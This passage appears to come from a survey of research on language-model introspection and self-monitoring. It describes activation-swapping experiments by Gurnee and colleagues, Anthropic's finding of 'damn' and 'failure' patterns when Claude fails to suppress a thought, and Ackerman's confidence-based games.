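Models may also detect mismatches they can't describe. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, but it still detected the change of language when a passage contained a French sentence. It must have been using information outside the patterns it can report, so a model's failure to mention a problem is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one.

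Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid, the patterns for "damn" and "failure" often became active. Claude seems to be monitoring itself and detecting the failure, but we don't know whether this has any effect. If it helps Claude regain control, the forbidden thought should fade sooner when the "damn" pattern becomes active than when it doesn't, and blocking that pattern should make the thought last longer.

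The clearest case of an internal state changing a model's next step is a choice between two options. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. After "happy", patterns such as "repeat" were active and the model chose A. After "sad", patterns such as "switch" were active and it chose B. When the researchers swapped the two sets of patterns without changing the text, both choices reversed. An internal assessment therefore determined what the model did next, which the text alone could not have shown. But the researchers had told the model that the outcome was bad and had named both strategies, so it didn't have to discover the problem or think of a response.

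Ackerman's experiments, which the survey also describes, come closer to testing both. They used games in which a model does better if it acts on how likely it is to know an answer, without having to state its confidence. Models could sometimes do this, but they might have judged how difficult a question was from the question alone, as an outsider could. Lindsey notes that one model appeared to use separate mechanisms to recognise whether it knew about a person or thing and to retrieve the facts. Such a model can avoid questions it would probably get wrong, but this doesn't help it find the mistake in an answer it has already begun.
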